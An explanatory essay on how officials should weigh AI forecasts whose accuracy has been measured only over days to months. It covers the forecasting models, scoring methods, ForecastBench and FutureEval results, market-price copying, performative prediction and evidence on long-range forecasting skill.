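# How institutions should act on AI-generated forecasts whose long-horizon reliability is unknown

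## What is an AI forecast, and what does it mean that its reliability is unknown?

An AI forecast is a prediction made by a machine-learning system, which is software that has learned patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It may be a single number, such as next quarter's inflation, or a range, or a probability. Central banks, weather services, retailers and investment firms already use such forecasts, mostly for events days to months away. Many decisions have much longer horizons, such as building a reservoir or a power station, which commits the owners for decades.

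Suppose an official must decide this year whether to build a reservoir that a region may need over the next twenty years. An AI system forecasts a 6% chance that demand will exceed the existing supply by 2046. Its developers can show scores for its past forecasts, but those forecasts were all about events at most a few months ahead. The official therefore has no direct evidence of how reliable the system's forecasts are over twenty years.

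Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog essay from July 2026, describes asking FutureSearch, a commercial system, for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to return an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments) gave 5 to 10%. The estimates agree well, but they could all rest on the same published reasons for pessimism and share the same mistake. The essay acknowledges that the ideal test would be to "wait until 2040 and see."

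### Three kinds of AI forecast

Statistical models work on tables of numbers. The European Central Bank (ECB) has used one since the end of 2022 in preparing its monetary policy, as Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) describe in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*. The model combines regression trees, which sort past periods into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether wage growth was above some threshold or whether many firms expected to raise prices. A tree forecasts inflation by finding the group that matches today's conditions and averaging the inflation that followed. A single tree's forecasts are erratic, so a "forest" averages many trees, as Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2023) explain in *Forecasting euro area inflation with machine learning models*. The ECB's version, a quantile regression forest, also keeps the spread of past outcomes,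 so it gives a range around its central forecast. It uses 60 variables on expectations, costs, activity and financial conditions.

Boosted trees, which are common in sales forecasting, are built in sequence, with each new tree fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) shows how to rewrite a forecast from this type of model as a weighted combination of past outcomes, with weights that reflect how closely each past episode resembles the present. Such a forecast can mislead when the present resembles the past only superficially. After the interest-rate rises of 2022, some of the variables in Goulet Coulombe's model signalled a US recession that did not happen.

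Newer "foundation" models for time series can forecast a user's data without having been trained on it. The model in *Chronos-2* (2026) does this and outputs quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities.

AI weather models forecast by repeating short predictions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside a conventional model that has the laws of physics in its code. According to ECMWF, AIFS learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It starts from current conditions, predicts the weather six hours ahead, and uses that prediction as the starting point for the next, continuing out to 15 days in the current version. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, makes 51 such runs. Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes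 how random noise inside the model makes the runs differ. If ten of the 51 runs bring heavy rain to a valley, the forecast probability of heavy rain there is about 20%.

An LLM forecaster is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that gives probabilities for future events, usually with the help of search and other tools. It suits questions where much of the evidence is in words. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that wants to know whether a property will gain value. The company can build a statistical model from past sales. A news report that a nearby building has begun to tilt does not fit into a table of sales data, though it clearly suggests that the price will fall.

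The investment firm Bridgewater has a forecasting system that works in stages. Several language-model agents independently research the same question. Each agent searches, reads the results, chooses further searches based on what it finds, and then gives a probability with written reasoning. A supervisor model reads all of these, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. A final statistical step moves the combined probability away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities that are too close to it. They often give around 60% when 85% would be right.

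That last step adjusts the odds, and a simple version would square them. A raw 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 16, or about 6%. So the official's 6% may have been 20% before the adjustment. Developers choose how strong to make the adjustment, and they can check that choice only against questions whose answers are already known.

AI forecasting systems vary a good deal in design. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 prize-winning builders of forecasting bots. One bot relied on a single prediction, while another combined 54. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also covers hybrids, in which a language model reads the news or coordinates the work and a statistical model handles the numbers.

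### How forecasts earn a score

A forecast resolves when its outcome becomes known and someone can score it. Its horizon is the time between when it is made and when it resolves, so the colds forecast has a horizon of about fourteen years. A track record is the set of scores for forecasts made before the event that have since resolved.

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score. Each forecast scores (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

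Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and the average squared error of those forecasts is about 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If only half of the events happened, the average would rise to 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

A raw score means little without the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Someone who quotes a correct base rate *b* for every question will get an average Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). For events that happen 6% of the time this is 0.056, which looks impressive but requires no knowledge of any particular case. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) therefore compares each model with a constant forecast at the base rate. It also uses a standard decomposition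 of the Brier score: a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for telling likelier events from less likely ones, plus the term *b*(1 − *b*), which depends only on the events. The constant forecast has no calibration penalty, but it is nearly useless because it gets no credit for telling events apart.

Judging a forecaster's reliability takes many resolved questions. One bot builder whom Dhawka and colleagues interviewed estimated that he needed at least 30 to 50, and perhaps more than 100, to judge his bot. For rare events, even 100 questions provide little evidence. If 100 independent events each have a true chance of 6%, six will happen on average, but any number from two to eleven would be unsurprising.

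### Measured error, known weakness and unmeasured reliability

A forecast has a measured error when people have scored the same system on many similar questions at the same horizon. The ECB's model nearly meets this standard for the coming quarter. Arce and colleagues compared its forecasts for each quarter of 2025 with the inflation that followed, although four quarters are few. Results at one horizon may not hold at another. Lenza and colleagues found their model more accurate than the ECB's survey of professional forecasters at shorter horizons but less accurate one year ahead, so a user who had seen only the short-horizon comparison would have chosen the less accurate one for the year ahead.

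Other forecasts are poor, but users who know their faults can work around them. Lang and Magnusson report that near-surface temperature forecasts from the first AIFS ENS can deteriorate beyond day seven, with episodes of false cold in some high places and around the Red Sea, and that the system predicts traces of rain in deserts where none fell. A planner can ignore the traces of desert rain and use the physics-based model for the doubtful temperatures. Similarly, if events that a system gives a 6% chance happen 20% of the time, its users can learn to read 6% as 20%.

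The official with the reservoir can't make such a correction, because nobody has scored the system's forecasts at twenty years. Its error at that range could be small or ruinous, so its reliability is unknown, which is different from low. Discarding the forecast as worthless assumes that its reliability is known, just as trusting it fully does.

The official cannot tell from the 6% which of these positions they are in. The figure is an estimate about the reservoir, whereas the system's reliability can be judged only from many of its forecasts. A system with an excellent record at twenty years, one with a very poor record and one with no record could all produce the same figure. Li and colleagues warn that people tend to place too much trust in numbers that look calibrated, especially in finance and policy.

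Asking the model how sure it is does not help much. One builder in the study by Dhawka and colleagues had his bot attach a confidence score to each of eight predictions. The scores clustered between 50 and 80 whatever the question, so he rescaled them by hand. Bugs can also be hard to notice. Another builder found that an error in his code sometimes put the wrong text into the model's instructions. The model still returned a probability, probably a much worse one, and nothing in the output showed the error.

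The 6% would be all the official needs if the AI system judged its own limits correctly, because a forecaster that can predict little about the next twenty years should already have stayed close to the base rate. Nobody has tested whether an AI system judges its limits correctly at twenty years, so relying on the 6% alone means assuming what the official is trying to find out.

Sometimes a little work is enough to measure a previously unmeasured error. In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) first scored their sales models at 28 days and 8 weeks, which suits store orders and promotions. Because terms with suppliers bind a retailer for a year, they later added a test 52 weeks ahead, using old sales data that the models had not seen. The reservoir forecast is harder to test because it concerns a single event, and a language model may well have read about the past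 decades we would want to test it on.

### Why so few long-range forecasts have a record

The most obvious reason that long-horizon reliability is unknown is that the outcomes take years. Some of the questions that Alur and colleagues used, from the public benchmark ForecastBench, resolve as late as 31 December 2050, but the outcomes they scored all fell between July 2024 and June 2025. Xu and colleagues point out that checks at the time of forecasting can reject a malformed answer or inconsistent reasoning but cannot verify the prediction. One bot builder regularly ran his system on whether humans will be extinct by 2100, because the news rarely changes the answer much. That makes the question a good test of whether the bot's answers are steady, but not of whether they are accurate.

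Meanwhile, the systems change. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet dated 19 February 2025 and retired on 19 February 2026. OpenAI will shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 for developers in April 2027, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, after about four months. New versions arrive even faster, with seven weeks between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. If each version lasts about a year, the official's forecast will come due some twenty versions later. Anyone who kept a copy can score it then, but the score will describe a model that is no longer available.

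Weather models are also replaced, but this does much less harm to their track records because their forecasts resolve quickly. ECMWF says it launched its AI ensemble in July 2025 and replaced it on 12 May 2026. The ensemble made four forecasts a day, each reaching fifteen days ahead, so more than a thousand had resolved by then. If a model forecasts twenty years ahead and is replaced after one, none of its forecasts at that horizon will have resolved. A model's record can also become a poor guide to its accuracy when the model stays the same but its inputs change. ECMWF had to replace the AI ensemble on the same day as it upgraded its physics-based system, because the old AI version did worse when it started from the new system's data. Similarly, an LLM forecaster depends on its search tools and instructions, and a change to either can alter its accuracy while the underlying model stays the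 same.

The official still has to decide about the reservoir, and so must settle how much weight to give the 6%, meaning how far to move towards it from the base rate for projects of this kind. This reliability weight can be any number from 0 to 1, and an official who ignores the forecast has chosen 0. If the figure then goes to a minister, someone must decide whether to mention that the system's record covers only a few months. And if the region's water engineers think 6% is far too low, someone needs the authority to override it and a better reason than disliking the answer.

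## How accurate have AI forecasters been over days to months?

The best LLM forecasters now predict events days to months ahead about as well as the most accurate people do. The evidence comes mainly from two public contests, ForecastBench and FutureEval. It is fairly good, but it covers a narrower kind of question than officials usually face.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Every question concerns an event whose outcome nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). This rules out leakage, which can occur in a backtest (a test on past events) when the model has already seen the outcome or hints of it.

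The organisers release 500 questions every two weeks, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates by filling in templates with data from economic statistics, share prices, Wikipedia and a database of political violence. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give the example of whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The other half are "market" questions, which come from forecasting websites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. In the main contest, forecasters also see the market's estimate, usually from ten days before their forecasts are due.

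Forecasters who enter in different years answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour anyone who got easy ones. The organisers therefore adjust for difficulty. For a market question, difficulty is the market's own squared error. If the market price was 30% and the event happened, the market scores 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% scores 0.36, which is 0.13 better than the market, and the organisers use that difference to compare forecasters. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers fit a statistical model to all the scores at once to separate each question's difficulty from each forecaster's skill.

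The comparison with people depends heavily on this adjustment, because the superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024. Karger and colleagues had 39 of them forecast on a set of 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best language model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

New systems wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard, because Bastani and colleagues found that it takes about that long to estimate accuracy reliably. A preliminary leaderboard ranks them after about ten days, using only dataset questions.

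### The results of 2026

In October 2025 superforecasters were still clearly ahead, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected AI models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

AI systems have likely matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means roughly that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The other systems had p-values between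 0.14 and 0.16. These high p-values don't prove equality, because a small sample can also produce them, and the human sample is small. Market questions make up half of the overall score, and Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that only 57 of those the superforecasters answered had resolved by August.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named AI system had done before. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

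FutureEval compares human and AI forecasters more directly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has a team of professional forecasters (its "Pros") compete in the same season as AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The points are logarithmic, so one point is roughly a 1% difference in the probability each side gave to the actual outcome. The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

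| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Did the Pros win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These figures are consistent with a small real advantage for either side. For the spring season, Metaculus reports a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

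Also, only the best bots matched the Pros. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, the team lost to the Pros by 12 points per question. Four of the ten Pros each beat every bot. A ministry that chose a bot at random would have no reason to expect it to be as accurate as a professional.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cups, which are open tournaments. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reports that a system from Preseen, a company he works with, came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares these to "exhibition results" and gives them less weight than a strict head-to-head contest. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

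### How far the best forecasters are from certainty

Matching the best human forecasters would be of little use if they were inaccurate. ForecastBench now publishes its scores on the Brier Index, which makes their accuracy easier to judge. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 100.

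In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports that on this scale superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8 on average. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that went on to happen and 31.1% to everything that didn't. Harford considers this much better than guessing but far from perfect foresight.

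That imaginary forecaster is always on the right side of 50%, which no real forecaster manages. A more realistic forecaster, who is well calibrated and answers every question with either 89% or 11%, would score almost the same, but about one in nine of their predictions would turn out wrong. Part of the shortfall from 100 comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves, since nobody can do better than 50% on a fair coin. For an official who has to act on the forecast, an error matters just as much whatever its source.

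The index is also a poor guide to change over time. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, although their forecasts, made in 2024, had not changed. The pool of questions had become harder, which lowered everyone's figure.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts collected only once, in July 2024. It says the human participants worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. Good Judgment is right about the updating but only partly right about working alone, because Karger and colleagues let the participants see and discuss one another's forecasts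 from about halfway through the nine-day exercise.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who worries that, with so many AI systems entering, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. This is a good reason to distrust the top system's exact rank, but chance is less likely to explain why systems from several separate companies score close to the superforecasters.

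The institute concedes that its comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Dominus checked, for market questions only, one way the adjustment could mislead. Forecasters can improve on the market more easily when the market's forecast is uncertain, so people who happened to draw more of those questions would look better than they are. Dominus found this effect, but correcting for it moved the superforecasters' score by less than 0.001.

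Alur and colleagues avoided the need to adjust for question difficulty by giving Bridgewater's system, the AIA Forecaster, the same questions that the superforecasters had answered. It scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters scored 0.1110, a difference too small to be meaningful. Because the test was a backtest, information about the future could have leaked to the system. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained such information.

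FutureEval has neither weakness, because the people and the bots forecast future events during the same months. Up to the middle of 2025 it was fair to say that the Pros had won all of Metaculus's contests by a large margin, but that doesn't fit either season of 2026. Good Judgment still said it in July 2026, when it cited the contests in its own favour. ForecastBench, FutureEval and the Bridgewater backtest have different flaws, but all put the best systems about level with very good human forecasters, so the frozen baseline alone is unlikely to explain the result.

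The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

### Do the systems add anything to the market price?

ForecastBench gives forecasters a price for each market question, so a system can do well by repeating it. GPT-4.5 came close to doing so. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices it was given, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Good Judgment complains that nobody has established whether the newer top-ranked systems do the same.

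Dominus measured how much each entry improved on the market. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. This standard is slightly harsh, because the price forecasters saw was ten days older and a little less accurate. Even so, about three-quarters of leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying the older price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to significantly beating the market. Dominus argues that both should be tested without the correction because other people had already singled them out, and both pass that test.

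Ordinary language models forecast much better on market questions when they are given the market price. ForecastBench tests its own basic models with and without it. Their median index on these questions is 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

In a Financial Times backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, an AI system did as well as the market but no better, according to Good Judgment. The system's written reasoning showed that it had relied on market-based trackers.

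The best evidence that an AI system can add information a prediction market lacks comes from Alur and colleagues. They tested the AIA Forecaster on 322 questions about politics, economics and technology from a busy prediction market, comparing forecasts on five dates for each question. The system scored 0.1258, worse than the market's 0.1106 (lower is better), but a combination of the two scored better than the market alone.

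A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them 90% and 50%, and the AI system gave them 50% and 80%. The market's Brier score is 0.13 and the system's is 0.145, where lower is better. Averaging the forecasts gives 70% and 65%, which scores 0.106.

Some AI systems add information to market prices, although most seem not to. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can hide differences in skill that become important where there are no prices. This matters for the reservoir because no market offers a price on the region's water demand in 2046, so an official should ask the developer how the system scored without prices. On the 76 market questions from ForecastBench's first round, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.085 without access to prediction markets and 0.075 when given the price, both better than the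 0.096 for the price alone. These results are encouraging, but 76 questions is a small sample.

### Conditional forecasts and other gaps

Officials often need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if some other event or policy comes first. For example, an official might ask how likely a water shortage is if the region repairs its leaking pipes instead of building the reservoir.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what conditional questions mean. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement and think AI systems are still below top superforecasters on these questions. They would not guess whether the systems are better or worse than an average smart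 person. A new benchmark should give a better measure within a few months.

Early ForecastBench results also suggested that models were weak at forecasting combinations of events. The first rounds included questions about pairs of events, such as the probability that both would happen or that only one would. Conditional forecasts depend on these joint probabilities. If the chance of a dry decade is 20%, and the chance of a dry decade with a shortage is 5%, then the chance of a shortage given a dry decade is 5/20, or 25%. The best model on these rounds, GPT-4o, scored 0.130 with the paired questions included. Karger and colleagues had not asked people about the pairs, so they multiplied the superforecasters' separate forecasts as if the events were unrelated. Even this crude method did better, scoring 0.076. Today's models are far better than GPT-4o, but published results do not show how much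 of this weakness remains.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show the official what effect a policy would have. For example, if regions tend to build reservoirs when they already expect shortages, building one would be associated with a higher chance of shortage without causing it. Researchers cannot rerun history to see what would have happened if a region had decided differently. According to Alexander, the institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

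Both halves of ForecastBench also consist entirely of yes-or-no questions, although the institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026. An engineer sizing a reservoir needs a range for future demand, and a good record on yes-or-no questions is only indirect evidence that a forecaster can provide a reliable one. Many of the topics are also far from policy. Alur and colleagues mention chess ratings on ForecastBench and podcast rankings in the Metaculus contests.

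### Which horizons have come due

Forecasters on ForecastBench give eight probabilities for each dataset question, for outcomes 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and one, three, five and ten years ahead. The scores that Karger and colleagues published stop at 180 days. The first round was in July 2024, so the first one-year forecasts came due in July 2025. As of December 2026, no multi-year forecast on a dataset question has resolved. The earliest three-year forecasts will resolve in July 2027, the earliest five-year ones in July 2029 and the earliest ten-year ones in July 2034.

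Some market questions with distant deadlines resolve early, but they can't make up for the missing evidence on long-range accuracy. The question about Mars can resolve as "yes" on any day that someone lands there, while a "no" normally has to wait until the deadline. The long-dated questions that have resolved so far will therefore include too many events that happened soon after the question was asked.

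The headline results of 2026 come from forecasts with especially short horizons. The name of Cassi's entry includes the date 10 May 2026. According to Dominus, an AI entry first passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, 50 days later. If the date in the name marks the entry's first round, every outcome counted in the July announcement was known within about ten weeks of the forecast. FutureEval's spring season opened in January, and all its questions had resolved by the end of May, according to Metaculus.

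Developers also have a reason to prefer questions that resolve soon, because quick scores let them improve their systems faster. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose in which every question is due to resolve the next day. Scores on long-horizon questions come too late to help in this way. ForecastBench's first three-year scores will arrive in 2027 and will be for models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo.

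## Does accuracy over months show accuracy over years?

Accuracy over months is weak evidence of accuracy over years, and weaker for some subjects than for others. Few people have made long-range forecasts that were later scored, and LLM forecasters are too new to have a record over several years. That leaves arguments about whether skill should last, a few studies of human forecasters, and tests of machines, mostly over short horizons so far.

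### Why skill might carry over

Much of what makes a forecaster good doesn't depend on the horizon. Good forecasters look up how often similar things have happened, research the case in front of them, and give probabilities that are consistent with one another. These skills matter as much for forecasting water demand in 2046 as for next month's inflation.

Consistency is the easiest of these to check. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly chance becomes 18% over twenty years and 63% over a hundred. Under the same formula, the official's 6% by 2046 corresponds to about 0.3% a year. If the same system gave a 5% chance of a shortage by 2031, the two forecasts together would imply only a 1% chance that the first shortage comes in the following fifteen years,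 which would be odd in a region with growing demand.

The Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters, also provides some evidence that skill fades slowly over the first year. Luke Muehlhauser discusses this evidence in a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the likelier side. Superforecasters did much better, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with a fairly slow decline beyond a year. But most of the project's questions ran for one to six months, so its results can't show what happens after ten years.

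In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) describe a dispute between sceptics, who think long-range political forecasting is futile, and "meliorists", who expect some subjects to remain predictable. The meliorists argue that anyone who gives the best forecasters no weight must be certain that some abrupt change has made their record worthless. That seems right, but it rules out only a weight of zero and doesn't show that the weight should be large. The sceptics worry more about false reassurance than about missed chances to improve foresight.

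### Why it may not

Over a few weeks most things stay as they are, so a forecaster can score well by predicting no change. Take an event with a 2% chance of happening each year. Over 30 days its chance is about 0.17%, and a forecaster who always says "0%" gets an average Brier score of 0.0017, which is almost perfect. Over twenty years the chance is 33%, and the same forecaster would average 0.33, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

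Disagreements that matter over decades can also be hard to detect with questions that cover only a few weeks. Suppose one forecaster thinks a dam has a 1% chance of failing each year and another thinks 4%. Over 30 days, their forecasts are 0.08% and 0.34%, and it would take thousands of such questions to tell who was right. Over twenty years, their forecasts are 18% and 56%. Li and colleagues recommend comparing a forecaster's accuracy with that of a constant forecast. This would catch a forecaster who has learned only to say "no", but the comparison has to be made at the horizon that matters to the decision.

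Another problem is structural breaks, which are lasting changes in how something works, such as a war, a new technology or a new political order, after which the old patterns mislead. If a break has a 5% chance of happening in any year, the chance of at least one is 0.4% over a month and 64% over twenty years. A careful forecaster allows for breaks by giving wider ranges and less extreme probabilities. But a record of monthly forecasts will contain few breaks, so it is weak evidence of whether the forecaster allows enough for them.

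Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, raises a similar concern about people who forecast the future of AI. Their reputations rest largely on predicting technical trends. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, but it also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has been roughly on track technically, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, which hasn't happened. Nardo argues that politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI develops, so a good record of predicting the technology will be worth less.

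The questions with scores are also an unusual selection, because people chose them partly for resolving soon. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of extrapolating from test scores to real forecasting as one of the field's two main problems. A model's score also depends heavily on the mix of subjects. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four language models 25 questions in each of six categories, without access to search. GPT-4.1 picked the right answer on 88% of the geopolitics questions but only 40% of the finance questions. These figures are rough because each category had only 25 questions, but a 48-point gap is too large to be due to chance. A model can also pick the right answer often and still give poor probabilities. GPT-4.1's Brier score on geopolitics was 0.40, far worse than GPT-5's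 0.14, although GPT-5 got slightly fewer answers right.

This selection doesn't always make the forecaster look better, because some long-range quantities are easier to forecast than next month's news. The size of the working-age population in 2046, for example, is easier to forecast than next month's share prices, because most of those people are already alive. An official should therefore ask whether the long-range question has similar causes to the short-range ones, and not judge by the horizon alone.

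### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Most published scores come from contests in which little depended on the answers. When AI systems on ForecastBench forecast riots in the Philippines, the local police probably did not change their plans in response. An official who pays for a forecast intends to act on it, and the action may change the outcome.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, an effect machine-learning researchers call performative prediction. The forecast may come true because people act on it, as when customers read that their bank will probably fail and rush to withdraw their money, or it may fail for the same reason, as when a warning of water shortages persuades a region to repair its pipes. Some everyday AI forecasts already have this problem. If a shop orders few coats because its model predicts weak sales, it will sell few coats, and the model will look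 accurate.

Suppose a region has a 40% chance of a shortage if nobody acts, and each percentage point in the published forecast prompts enough investment to lower the risk by one point. Publishing 40% removes the risk completely, so the forecast looks badly wrong. Only a forecast of 20% matches the risk it produces, because publishing it lowers the risk from 40% to 20%. A developer who rewarded a system for calibration here would train it to publish 20%, although people would be safer if it published 40%.

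If a disaster doesn't happen, the warning may still have been right. If a region repairs its pipes after a warning of a 40% chance of a water shortage, and no shortage follows, the repairs may have worked. The region may also have been lucky, since it had a 60% chance of avoiding a shortage even without repairs, or the warning may have been too pessimistic. The forecast was for a future without repairs, which nobody will ever observe. To score the forecaster fairly, the official would need a second forecast, made in advance, that assumed the region would make the repairs.

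Luck makes long-range accuracy hard to judge even when nobody responds to a forecast. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or vastly smaller. At 5% a year, there would still be a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war. The peaceful outcome therefore favours "almost no risk" over "5% a year" by a factor of about 3.6, which is real evidence but far too weak to rule out the higher figure. Nor does the outcome vindicate someone whose warnings never come true, because outcomes alone cannot show whether those warnings were sound or worthless.

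### What people's long-range forecasts have shown

Muehlhauser studied past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found that he could learn very little from them. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise, such as a 1967 forecast of the US population aged 14 and over in 2000, but the later statistics disagreed with one another or used different age groups. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare their forecasts with. His organisation commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but he advises against drawing major conclusions from that too.

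The psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier Expert Political Judgment project avoided most of these faults. In Tetlock's summary, expert accuracy declined towards chance five years out. Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed from that summary. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005.

Tetlock and colleagues have now scored the 25-year forecasts that came due in 2022. They had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes. Everyone gave probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, spending about a minute on each country. The researchers counted forecasters who had worked or published on the subject as specialists.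 The table gives all the forecasters' Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and horizon | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
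| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column has an unfair advantage because it uses frequencies that nobody could have known until 2022. People still beat it at 25 years on both subjects. The nuclear specialists beat it comfortably, giving an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't.

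Forecast errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Specialists had no advantage on borders at any horizon, but on nuclear weapons they had a clear one by the ten-year horizon and kept it at longer ones. This is the best evidence that an early advantage lasts, though it covers only two subjects. It suggests checking whether a forecaster already does better than a layperson on the same subject at a shorter range.

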